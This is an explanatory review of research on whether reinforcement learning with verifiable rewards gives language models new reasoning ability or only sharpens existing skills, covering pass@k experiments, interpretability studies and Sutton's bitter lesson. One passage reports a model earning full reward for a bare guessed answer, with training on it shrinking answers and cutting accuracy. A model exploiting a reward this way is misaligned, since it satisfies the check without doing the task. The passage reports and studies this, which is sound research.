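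The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but missed four that the starting model had solved.

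Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked similar. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

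The researchers also checked the reasoning by hand, starting with problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems that each model solved, the base model produced one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

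These checks are reassuring, but Yue and colleagues print two solutions as examples of the base model's correct reasoning, and one of them contains errors. The problem gives the numbers of people who own each of four things, which add up to 2,024, but the model writes 1,924. It then writes 805 for a quantity that should be 905, so the errors cancel and it reaches the right answer, 73. The method in its last attempt is sound, so the answer isn't a pure guess, but readers can evidently disagree about what counts as a correct chain of thought.

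Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. On held-out competition problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, depending on the algorithm. Pass@256 was 69.1% before training and between 67.0% and 69.7% afterwards. On MATH500, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model even at 256 attempts. In this experiment, training barely changed the range of problems the model could solve, and the choice of algorithm made little difference. With longer GRPO training, pass@256 on the held-out problems fell from 68.3% at step 150 to 63.9% at step 450, while pass@1 rose from 25.1% to 28.3%.

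They also drew a stronger conclusion, that the base model could already produce all the reasoning its trained version used. As support, they showed that the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as the answers it tended to write itself. But they tested this on only two AIME problems, which is weak evidence for a claim about all of a model's reasoning.

Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs stayed well above its base model at every k. This comparison is a useful control because it shows that pass@k can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

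In *Reasoning with Sampling*, published in October 2025, Karan and Du obtained gains similar to those of reinforcement learning without training the model. Their method favours complete answers that are already likely under the base model by raising each answer's probability to a power. With a power of four, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes 81 times as likely. The method needs more computation for every answer. The result shows that much of the usual gain was available in those base models without any change to their weights, although it does not show that reinforcement learning works in the same way.

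### Newly solved problems can hide behind lost ones

Pass@256 can fall even when training teaches a model to solve new problems, because the change is gains minus losses. Suppose the base model in the example could solve only 90 of the 100 problems, and the trained model solves 60, including the 10 that the base model could not. Pass@256 would drop from 89% to 60%.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that something like this happens in practice. RLVR usually samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is practically 100%. More training on the problem can therefore make the model more reliable but can't raise its pass@256. It also keeps strengthening the solutions the model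 already favours, which may cause rarer solutions to other problems to disappear.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, going through the set 20 times. Most of the benefit came early. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model could solve some of these early in training, but later it could no longer solve a larger number of other problems.

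In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts were wrong. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from such problems, so they gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, which made the model less likely to repeat it. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Their final method gives most weight to problems with no correct attempts and ignores those the model already solves often. The table compares its pass@256 with that of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

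| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

On three of the four tests the new method only kept the base model's range, and the 10-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems. The method was also less reliable than GRPO on OlympiadBench, with a pass@1 of 37.1% compared with 39.6%. The experiment is better evidence that developers can avoid losing range than that they can extend it by much. It also used only one training set and a 7-billion-parameter model.

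A model may also keep the skill behind a solution it no longer finds. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9. A program can list every solution, so Zhou and Li could count the ones a model had stopped finding. Between steps 50 and 275 of training, a 3-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of valid solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

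Zhou and Li then wrote the first number and operation for the model, choosing openings it rarely used. With this help, it completed a solution of that kind 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without it. At step 50, it had done so only 11.3% of the time with the same help. The model had become better at finishing these solutions, even though it had almost stopped starting them on its own.

### Longer training and harder problems

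Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning could give a model abilities its base model lacked. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia tested this in *ProRL* (2025) by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps. The training tasks covered mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Like DeepSeek with R1-Zero, they replaced the reference copy of the model from time to time. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The improvement was greatest where the starting model was weak, so the choice of tasks may have mattered as much as the length of training.

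These causes are hard to separate in ordinary models because nobody knows exactly what they learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training very small models (100 million parameters each) from scratch on artificial word problems. The pretraining data contained only problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of different lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

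On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points if the training problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations worked well and also helped on problems with 15 to 20. Much easier or much harder training problems did not give the same benefit.

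Pretraining also had to supply the basic skills. The researchers described some problems in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, and varied how often the model had seen that setting in pretraining. If simple examples in that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning could extend the skill to problems with 20 operations. With 0.1% or none, it failed. For the same total computation, mid-training (additional pretraining on problems of the right difficulty) followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems.

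Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides tested different kinds of problem. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well, while studies that found new ability often used unfamiliar puzzles. This explanation fits most of the results, but a model of this size trained only on artificial arithmetic is very different from a working language model.

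*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to five ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers had each model attempt every training problem 256 times to find the problems at the edge of its ability. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 of these, and the researchers trained the smaller model on those solutions before applying GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

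The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts. Chance would produce some of these successes, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will usually fail 256 times in a row and may succeed at least once in the next 256. But chance should also produce about as many cases in which the base model succeeded and the trained model failed, and the published totals imply only 38.

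The result is harder to interpret because the teacher's solutions add a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to expand the range of problems a model can solve. The comparison with ordinary RLVR does not separate the effect of these solutions from that of the curriculum. Some starting scores also look too low. Qwen3-8B got 20.3% on MATH500 in one attempt, less than half the 49.8% of the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the newer model was reaching its output limit or formatting its answers badly, some of the "new" solutions may come from fixing that. Ordinary RLVR also raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

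### Building long solutions from familiar steps

A model can fail a long problem even when it has every skill the problem requires. If it gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all five with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. Training that raises accuracy on each step to 70% raises that probability to 0.7^5, or about 17%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested whether reinforcement learning can produce this effect. They invented four systems of symbols with their own rules, including a simplified Enigma machine and the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families only on single operations, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. The base models had failed some of these expressions in all 128 attempts. After training, the success rate reached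 at least one in eight on 22.6% of those expressions, and averaged 60% across that 22.6%. Multiplying together the accuracies of the separate steps gave a good prediction of success on the whole expression.

Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, though they accept that training may not have given the model new knowledge. Their example shows how much depends on the definition. A base model with a 0.2% success rate has about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 1,024. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, who used up to 1,024 attempts, the base model probably already had the ability. If the problem took ten steps instead of five, the base model would need about 170,000 attempts for one success on average, while the trained model would need about 35, so saying that the base model could already solve it would have little practical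 meaning.

Despite the gains, the Llama and Gemma models lost some single-step skills they had mastered before training, while Qwen lost few.

Wang and colleagues rewarded single steps, but a reasoning model usually has to learn from the final answer to the whole problem. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse mathematically when this can work. In their simplified model, a chain of thought is a series of choices among skills that the language model already has. For each skill at each step, they define the ratio

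ρ = P(correct answer | the model uses the skill here) / P(correct answer | it does not).

Suppose that 75% of attempts at the pencil problem succeed if they begin by multiplying 7 by 12, and 5% succeed otherwise. Then ρ, the ratio of the two success rates, is 15. The expected change in the model's preference for a skill depends on 1 − 1/ρ, so training strengthens that preference when ρ is above 1 and weakens it when ρ is below 1.

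If the right step always has a clear advantage, the amount of training needed grows with the square of the solution's length, so a solution twice as long takes roughly four times as many updates. If partial progress gives almost no advantage, the training needed can grow exponentially with length. One example is a puzzle in which the model must decide whether certain digits in a string of zeros and ones add up to an even number, without being told which digits count. A model that has found all but one of them is still right only half the time, so it earns hardly any more reward than a model that has found none.

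The outcome can also depend on the base model. In one small example, training led to perfect answers if the model initially chose the right skill more than a third of the time. Below a third, it settled on a wrong method that earned the reward in half the cases. Barzilai and colleagues assume that training only selects among existing skills, so their theory can explain how new combinations of skills arise but can't test whether training creates new skills.

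### What researchers agree on, and for which models

Researchers on both sides agree that RLVR makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, and that prolonged ordinary training on familiar problems tends to reduce the variety of solutions. The later studies give fairly good evidence that this narrowing can be avoided and that a model can learn to complete longer chains of steps than before.

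Researchers still disagree about whether a new combination of old skills is a new ability, which is partly a dispute about words. They also disagree about a factual question, which is how much ability ordinary reinforcement learning adds on realistic problems, without a teacher or specially chosen tasks. Pass@k can't settle this alone because it measures answers. New features inside the network would be more direct evidence of added ability.

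Nearly all of these experiments used models with 100 million to 32 billion parameters, and many ran for only a few hundred training steps. DeepSeek trained the much larger R1-Zero for far longer, after the same approach had failed on two smaller models. Frontier developers can also train models to use tools and respond to feedback over many turns, which Yue and colleagues suggested as a way to go beyond the base model.

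Not all of these differences make new ability more likely. A larger base model may already solve more of the training problems, which leaves less to add, though it also has more skills to combine. Even a developer that can test both its base model and its trained model would struggle to tell whether training added ability on the hardest problems, because the base model might need millions of attempts to succeed once. The small-model results are therefore useful for judging what the standard recipe does on familiar problems, but they are a poor guide to the limits of frontier training.

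### What each answer would mean for the bitter lesson

If training mostly selects, most of a reasoning model's ability comes from pretraining. That would still fit Sutton's claim that methods which use more computation win, since pretraining is such a method. It would lend less support to his advice to let machines discover things for themselves, because the base model learned to reason from mostly human-written text. Spending more on reinforcement learning alone would also bring diminishing gains until developers build a better base model.

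If training adds ability, reasoning models are closer to the Go programs that improved through self-play. More reinforcement learning should then keep extending the range of problems they can solve, and they would be a direct example of the lesson.

The experiments on combining skills point to something in between. Trial and error can assemble solutions that the base model would almost never have produced, but it needs component skills from pretraining and problems of the right difficulty. Choosing those problems is a form of design, although a developer can automate it by counting how often the model succeeds, without knowing how to solve them. The teacher's solutions in the curriculum experiment fit the lesson less well, because they reintroduce worked examples to a method that was appealing for not needing them.

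## What studies of the models' internals have found

Since 2025, researchers have studied what reinforcement learning changes inside the network. Most find that it mainly makes better use of what the base model already had, but they disagree about whether it also builds anything new.

### The tools

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A feature is a direction in these activations that tends to appear with something recognisable, such as an expression of doubt. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate each list of activations h as a sum of a few directions:

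h ≈ b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m

Here b is a constant, d_j is the direction of feature j, and z_j is how active the feature is. For any one token, nearly all the z's are zero.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read something from a model's activations, such as whether the last calculation was wrong. Probes and features show what information is present in a network, but only an intervention such as steering can show that the model's output depends on it. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes, to see whether its behaviour changes.

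### Steering a base model

An early study, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), found directions that control how often models distilled from R1 backtrack or express uncertainty. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, then tested whether a base model could reason like its trained version if it received the right nudge at the right moment. Their method had three steps:

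1. They collected 430,122 sentences that reasoning models had written while answering exam questions, and used a small sparse autoencoder to sort them into kinds of reasoning step.
2. For each kind, they computed a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model had written.
3. The base model wrote a solution while the reasoning model processed the same text. When the reasoning model's activations indicated a certain kind of step, a program added the matching vector to the base model.

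In the first version of the study, this hybrid closed up to 91% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models while steering 12% of the tokens. But most of the reasoning models were distilled from R1.

The 2026 conference version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* covers nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models come from the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, whose developers applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. The table shows what share of the gap the hybrid recovered for these four on school word problems (GSM8K) and two sets of competition problems.

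| Model size | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| 1.5 billion | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| 7 billion | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| 32 billion | 94% | 60% | 49% |

Recovery averages 76% for models trained with reinforcement learning, compared with about 11% for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones. The first version of their paper based the claim about timing largely on distilled models, for which it turned out to be mostly wrong. For the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model on GSM8K, recovery fell from 56% in the first version to −3% in the second.

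Control experiments support the result for reinforcement learning. In two of the pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the kind of step at random cut this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions left the hybrid worse than the base model.

The average is better than the result on competition problems, where about half of the two larger models' gain is still unexplained. Some of the gap on GSM8K may also come from how the researchers ran the base models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6% in the first version but only about 69.5% in the second, which limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so the base model may have been able to show some of the "recovered" ability under a different test setup. The hybrid also still needs the reasoning model to choose the moments, so the method doesn't explain how that model chooses them.

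Training may also change more than the timing of reasoning steps. Ward, Lin and colleagues, in *Reasoning finetuning repurposes latent representations*, computed a direction for backtracking from a base model's activations. Adding it made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. Training had apparently changed how the network responds to a signal it already had. Venhoff and colleagues did get base models to take steps like backtracking, but they used vectors optimised to reproduce a reasoning model's text, which may therefore contain information that the base model's own signal lacks.

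### Features during training

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) supports the contrast with distillation by a different method, using a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on several models at once to see which features they share. In Qwen models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning on written examples created many features specific to the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning created far fewer and mostly changed how strongly the model used shared features. This difference also fits the pass@k results for distilled models.

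The best evidence for new features comes from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026). It follows Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through 29 checkpoints, or saved copies, from a 58-step training run on competition problems. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the final model and applied it to the earlier checkpoints. They scored each feature by how much more strongly it responded to words associated with reasoning than to other words.

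The researchers describe a core of reasoning features that the base model already had and that training strengthened. Another 13 features scored near zero at first and rose steadily. One responded to the phrase "The final answer is", one to the start of a step that breaks up the problem, one to "we can write" before a new equation, and one to words such as "test" and "using". The researchers conclude that training built reasoning behaviours that the base model lacked.

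That is a strong conclusion to draw from these features. The first is an answer format, and a base model trained on mathematical text can presumably write all four kinds of phrase. A near-zero score may mean only that the model rarely showed a habit, as when R1-Zero rarely wrote "wait". The number of features also depends on the definition, and a different criterion in the same paper gives 26 for training on the full dataset.

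Even truly new features do not necessarily improve reasoning. The researchers also trained separate models on easy, medium and hard problems, defining "hard" as problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Hard problems produced 35 features of their own, compared with five for easy problems and four for medium ones. But the model trained on hard problems averaged 31.9% on five benchmarks, while the one trained on medium problems averaged 38.1%. Training on hard problems strengthened some features that responded to the letters that label points in geometry, or to the code for subscripts.

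The model answered a hard geometry question with just "40", which happened to be right, and earned the full reward. When the researchers trained the model on this problem alone, its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

In October 2026, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* reported another checkpoint study, of instruction-tuned models trained by reinforcement learning on games. The features that training strengthened were tied to the prompt, whereas earlier work had found reasoning-related features tied to the model's own discussion of a problem. This may be because games and mathematics train different things, but the result gives little support to the idea that reinforcement learning generally builds reasoning features.

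### Probes for arithmetic errors

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied whether training makes a model better at registering its own mistakes. They used 13 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B, from step 200 to step 2,600 of its reinforcement learning. They took GSM8K problems the model had solved, inserted an error into an early step of each solution (for instance, by adding 3 to a number), and let the model continue. They then trained probes to tell the corrupted solutions from the sound ones.

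They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen corrupted example as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. For the added 3, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a spread no larger than the measurement error. Scores for two other kinds of error were also flat. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

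A flat result could mean that the probes were too weak to detect a change. To check this, Bangera and Gupta trained similar probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. These scored 0.93 at the final answer but performed close to chance at the intermediate steps, so they detected a clear effect of training in the output but not in the reasoning.

Bangera and Gupta claim more in their title than their experiment can show. The first checkpoint comes after 200 steps of training, so the probes would miss any change before that. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, which may have required little internal change. They also report that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% and take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That is a difference of three problems out of 128. A rise would be slightly better evidence that training had extended the model's range than that the knowledge was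 already there.

### Small changes to the weights

Other researchers have examined how much of the network has to change. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) froze a model's original weights and trained only one steering vector per layer. In a model with 8 billion parameters, these vectors contained about 130,000 numbers, or 0.0016% of the parameter count. With them, the model matched the performance of one fully trained by reinforcement learning.

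A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), identified what some of the vectors do. The one in the last layer mainly makes the model more likely to open its answer with a word such as "To" or "Step". Adding that word to the start of the answer, without any training, raised the model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. The vector in the second-to-last layer instead works almost entirely through the part of the layer that processes each token separately.

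For full training, researchers can split the change in a weight matrix, ΔW, into simpler pieces:

ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction, v, and shifts the output along one direction, u. The σ's are the sizes of the pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. The first piece is called the rank-1 component. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, the full change has 16 million numbers, while the rank-1 component can be described with about 8,000.

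Earlier work had found that the rank-1 component accounts for nearly all the improvement in reasoning. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, examined what the rest does. They trained on the Countdown number puzzle and, every 10 steps, discarded everything except the rank-1 component. Training reward was much lower than in an ordinary run, but accuracy on new puzzles was only slightly lower. They suggest that much of the ordinary run's extra reward comes from fitting the training problems too closely.

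The rest of the change still matters for other abilities. When Ye and colleagues kept only the rank-1 component of the change in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model's score for following format instructions fell from 53.4% to 46.7%, and its safety test score fell from 86.6% to 82.2%. Most of the other models they tested showed similar losses.

The rank-1 component is a small part of the change that reinforcement learning makes, so it would be wrong to call the whole change low-rank. Ye and colleagues also had to scale the component up before it had much effect. They argue that rank-1 changes are natural because each token's update has rank 1. This does not explain why one component accounts for so much of the gain, because a sum of many such updates can have any rank, and updates in ordinary fine-tuning have the same form.

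The small amount of information in the reward may explain part of it. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in training, so its accuracy reward supplied at most about 5.3 million bits, or two thirds of a megabyte, to a network with 671 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues cite a similar argument from the company Thinking Machines, which found that reinforcement learning worked as well when it trained only small low-rank additions to a model as when it trained all of the model's weights.

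### Where the findings conflict

The studies measure different things, so several of their results could be true of the same model. Suppose training leads a model to write down the intermediate 84 in the pencil problem more often, while its ability to multiply stays the same. Steering would show that the base model already had the skill and needed only to use it at the right moment. A feature for "we can write" might rise from near zero and look new. Probing would show that the model registers a wrong 74 no better than before. If one push in the right direction were enough to produce the habit, the useful change in the weights would be small.

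The 13 features do not seriously conflict with the crosscoder result, since they make up about one in 1,900 of the features in their autoencoder, and the crosscoder study found few new features rather than none. The disagreement is over what the 13 features mean. Removing them from the trained model, or adding them to the base model, would show whether the gain depends on them.

There is better agreement that reinforcement learning reuses most of what the base model has, and that its effects are concentrated in a small number of tokens or directions. The token-replacement experiment by Zhang and colleagues also supports this. But this agreement covers the part of the gain that is easiest to reproduce, and the steering results suggest that the part left out grows as models get larger and problems get harder.

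### How long the explanations took

The table measures each delay from the publication of R1-Zero because outsiders could not study o1's weights. Counting from o1's release would add four months to each delay.

| Date | Months after R1-Zero | What researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 0 | DeepSeek publishes R1-Zero |
| March 2025 | 2 | Liu and colleagues find reflection in the base model and a length bias in the algorithm |
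| April 2025 | 3 | Yue and colleagues find that base models catch up when given many attempts |
| May 2025 | 4 | *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* matches full training with one vector per layer |
| June 2025 | 5 | *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* finds directions for backtracking in distilled models |
| October 2025 | 9 | Venhoff and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the timing of existing skills |
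| April 2026 | 15 | *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* finds few new features after reinforcement learning |
| May 2026 | 16 | *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports 13 new ones |
| By October 2026 | 21 | Bangera and Gupta find no change in how a model represents errors, and *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* finds mainly prompt-related changes |

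Explanations have lagged, but the first ones arrived fairly quickly. Researchers had corrected parts of DeepSeek's account within three months and had partial results about the internals within five. The first attempt to divide the gain into existing skills and timing took nine months, and the researchers later had to withdraw the claim for distilled models. After 21 months, there is still no explanation that several groups have reproduced and that predicts the effect of altering one part of the network.

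These explanations also cover only some of the important models. The largest model that Venhoff and colleagues or Ye and colleagues examined has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as R1-Zero. Most of the work concerns mathematics, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of reasoning step are biased towards it. When the first version of their paper appeared, people had been using R1 for nine months, and general reasoning models had already reached gold-medal scores at the IMO. Developers may know more about their own models than they publish, but outsiders cannot check.

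### Whether any finding has improved training

The clearest attempt to use these findings is in the May 2026 study, which used its reasoning features as a training signal. The method gave more weight to tokens that led to larger changes in those features. When every attempt at a problem earned the same reward, it ranked the attempts by how active the features were instead.

The resulting model averaged 38.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on the full dataset. Two extra problems out of 30 on the 2024 AIME account for about three quarters of that gain. The baseline is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists ordinary training at 37.6%. Training only on problems of medium difficulty reached 38.1%, and choosing those problems required only a count of how often the model succeeded, with no knowledge of its internals.

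Ye and colleagues say that their rank-1 method is not an effective way to improve training because it damages the model's other abilities. Training a few vectors or a low-rank addition can reduce the computation needed for reinforcement learning, but it has been reported only to match full training, not to beat it. Bangera and Gupta suggest that developers could train an error-detecting probe once and reuse it on later checkpoints to save computation when checking answers.

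So far, examining the algorithm and the scores has led to more useful corrections than studying the models' internals. Dr. GRPO, for example, came from analyzing the training formula, which anyone could do without looking inside the network.

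## Do these cases support the bitter lesson?

Rewarding correct answers has improved language models a great deal, while studies of their internals have so far done little to improve training. Sutton's bitter lesson compares simple methods with designed ones, so this contrast supports it less than it appears to. The best evidence on the lesson is what happened when researchers removed a system's designed parts, and the cases so far allow several such comparisons.

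| Case | Simple part, scaled up | Designed part | Result without the designed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rewards for correct final answers | Step scoring and tree search, which DeepSeek tried and dropped | 77.9% on the 2024 AIME; DeepSeek published no score with them |
| R1 | The same rewards | Readable examples, further fine-tuning and learned judges | About the same on the AIME, but almost 600 points lower on Codeforces and much worse at following instructions |
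| o1-ioi and o3 | Reinforcement learning on a general model | Subtasks, clustering and a submission strategy | o3 scored 395.64 without them; o1-ioi scored 213 with them and about 156 with random selection |
| AlphaProof and Deep Think | Learning by trial and error | Formal proofs in Lean and a tree search | A general model scored 35 points at the 2025 IMO; the formal systems had scored 28 in 2024 |
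| DeepSearch | Rewards for correct answers, on a small model | Tree search during training | A gain of 0.32 points in 1,883 GPU-hours; with the search, 1.25 points in 330 |
| Curriculum training | Rewards for correct answers | Problems of chosen difficulty and a teacher's solutions | Average pass@256 fell by 0.5 points; with them, it rose by 9.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Many rounds of writing, checking and revising proofs | A second judge to check the first | The first judge's reports scored 0.85 for quality; with the second judge, 0.96 |
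| HAGeo | Fast search for geometry proofs | Rules for adding points to a diagram | 25 of 30 problems with random points; 28 with the rules |

The designed systems lost mainly to newer and stronger models, such as o3 and Deep Think. When researchers kept the model or program the same, the designed part usually helped. R1 is a partial exception, because its extra stages lowered its scores in science and on the Chinese olympiad.

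This is close to the historical pattern Sutton described, but it is much weaker evidence that the simpler of two systems is better at any given moment. The table probably makes design look more effective than it was, because researchers tend to publish the designs that worked, and neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI reported scores for the ones it abandoned.

### The case for simple methods

OpenAI concluded in its paper on competitive programming that scaling up general-purpose reinforcement learning offers "a robust path toward state-of-the-art AI in reasoning domains". Part of the argument is that work on task-specific methods can be wasted. OpenAI built o1-ioi's selection procedure for one contest, and its next model did better without it. General training can improve performance on many tasks at once.

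Sutton made a similar case with David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data is running out as a source of progress and that systems will have to learn from the results of their own actions. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more. They also quote DeepSeek's explanation of its success with R1: "we simply provide it with the right incentives".

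The AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland has described a related pattern, in which human data gets a system started and reinforcement learning then makes that data unnecessary. AlphaGo began by imitating expert games, but its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing itself and beat AlphaGo. In the video game Minecraft, earlier programs learned from recordings of human players, and DreamerV3 later found diamonds without any recordings. In theorem proving, AlphaProof followed systems trained on human proofs. Hoogland's last example is a language model pretrained on all human text, and he doesn't say what will follow it.

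Readers objected that AlphaGo already used self-play as well as expert games. DreamerV3 earned a reward at each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, and its developers made blocks easier to break. AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, so it resembles AlphaGo more than AlphaZero. The change from AlphaGo to AlphaZero is therefore the only clear case of the full pattern. Current reasoning models are still at the AlphaGo stage, since even R1-Zero started from a base model trained on human text.

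### Sutton's doubts and Karpathy's reply

Sutton is unsure that language models are an example of his lesson. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that they use massive computation but said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case where building in human knowledge helped only for a while.

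Sutton's deeper objection is that pretraining has no goal. A model that predicts the next word learns what a person would say, but it gets no feedback afterwards on whether that was the right thing to say. Patel replied that imitation gives a model a good starting point, because it then gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those. Sutton said that you can always start from human knowledge, but that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that researchers become attached to the human-knowledge approach and lose to people using more scalable methods.

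For reasoning models, the evidence so far favours Patel, since DeepSeek's method worked only when the base model was already good enough. But Sutton's prediction is about the long run, and he gave no date, so current results can't refute it.

He also made an exception for mathematics. He told Patel that a system solving mathematical problems can have the goal of finding the proof, whereas knowledge of the physical world has to come from observing what happens. This helps reconcile the interview with the essay he and Silver had published five months earlier, in which they treat DeepSeek's results as a success for self-generated data. His criticism therefore applies more to the pretraining of reasoning models than to the reinforcement learning that follows.

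Silver and Sutton also warn that a model trained on human data may inherit its errors. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each view by testing ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton want AI systems to do the same, with rewards based on measurements such as exam results or the strength of a new material. They accept that moving away from human ways of thinking may make future systems harder to interpret.

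Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied to the interview a few days later in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) and agreed with much of the criticism. People write the pretraining text, select the fine-tuning examples and adjust the mix of reinforcement learning tasks, so no laboratory has a single clean algorithm that learns from experience alone.

Karpathy doubted, however, that such an algorithm is available. AlphaZero learned from nothing, but Go is a small, closed world with fixed rules. Animals, the other usual example, don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, which it could not learn by moving its muscles at random, so most of that ability must come from evolution. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on the internet, which Karpathy called "our crappy evolution". He concluded that language models are "practically" in line with the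 bitter lesson, at least compared with most earlier systems, and that the pure version is a goal developers may never reach. He put his uncertainty about this view at a double-digit percentage.

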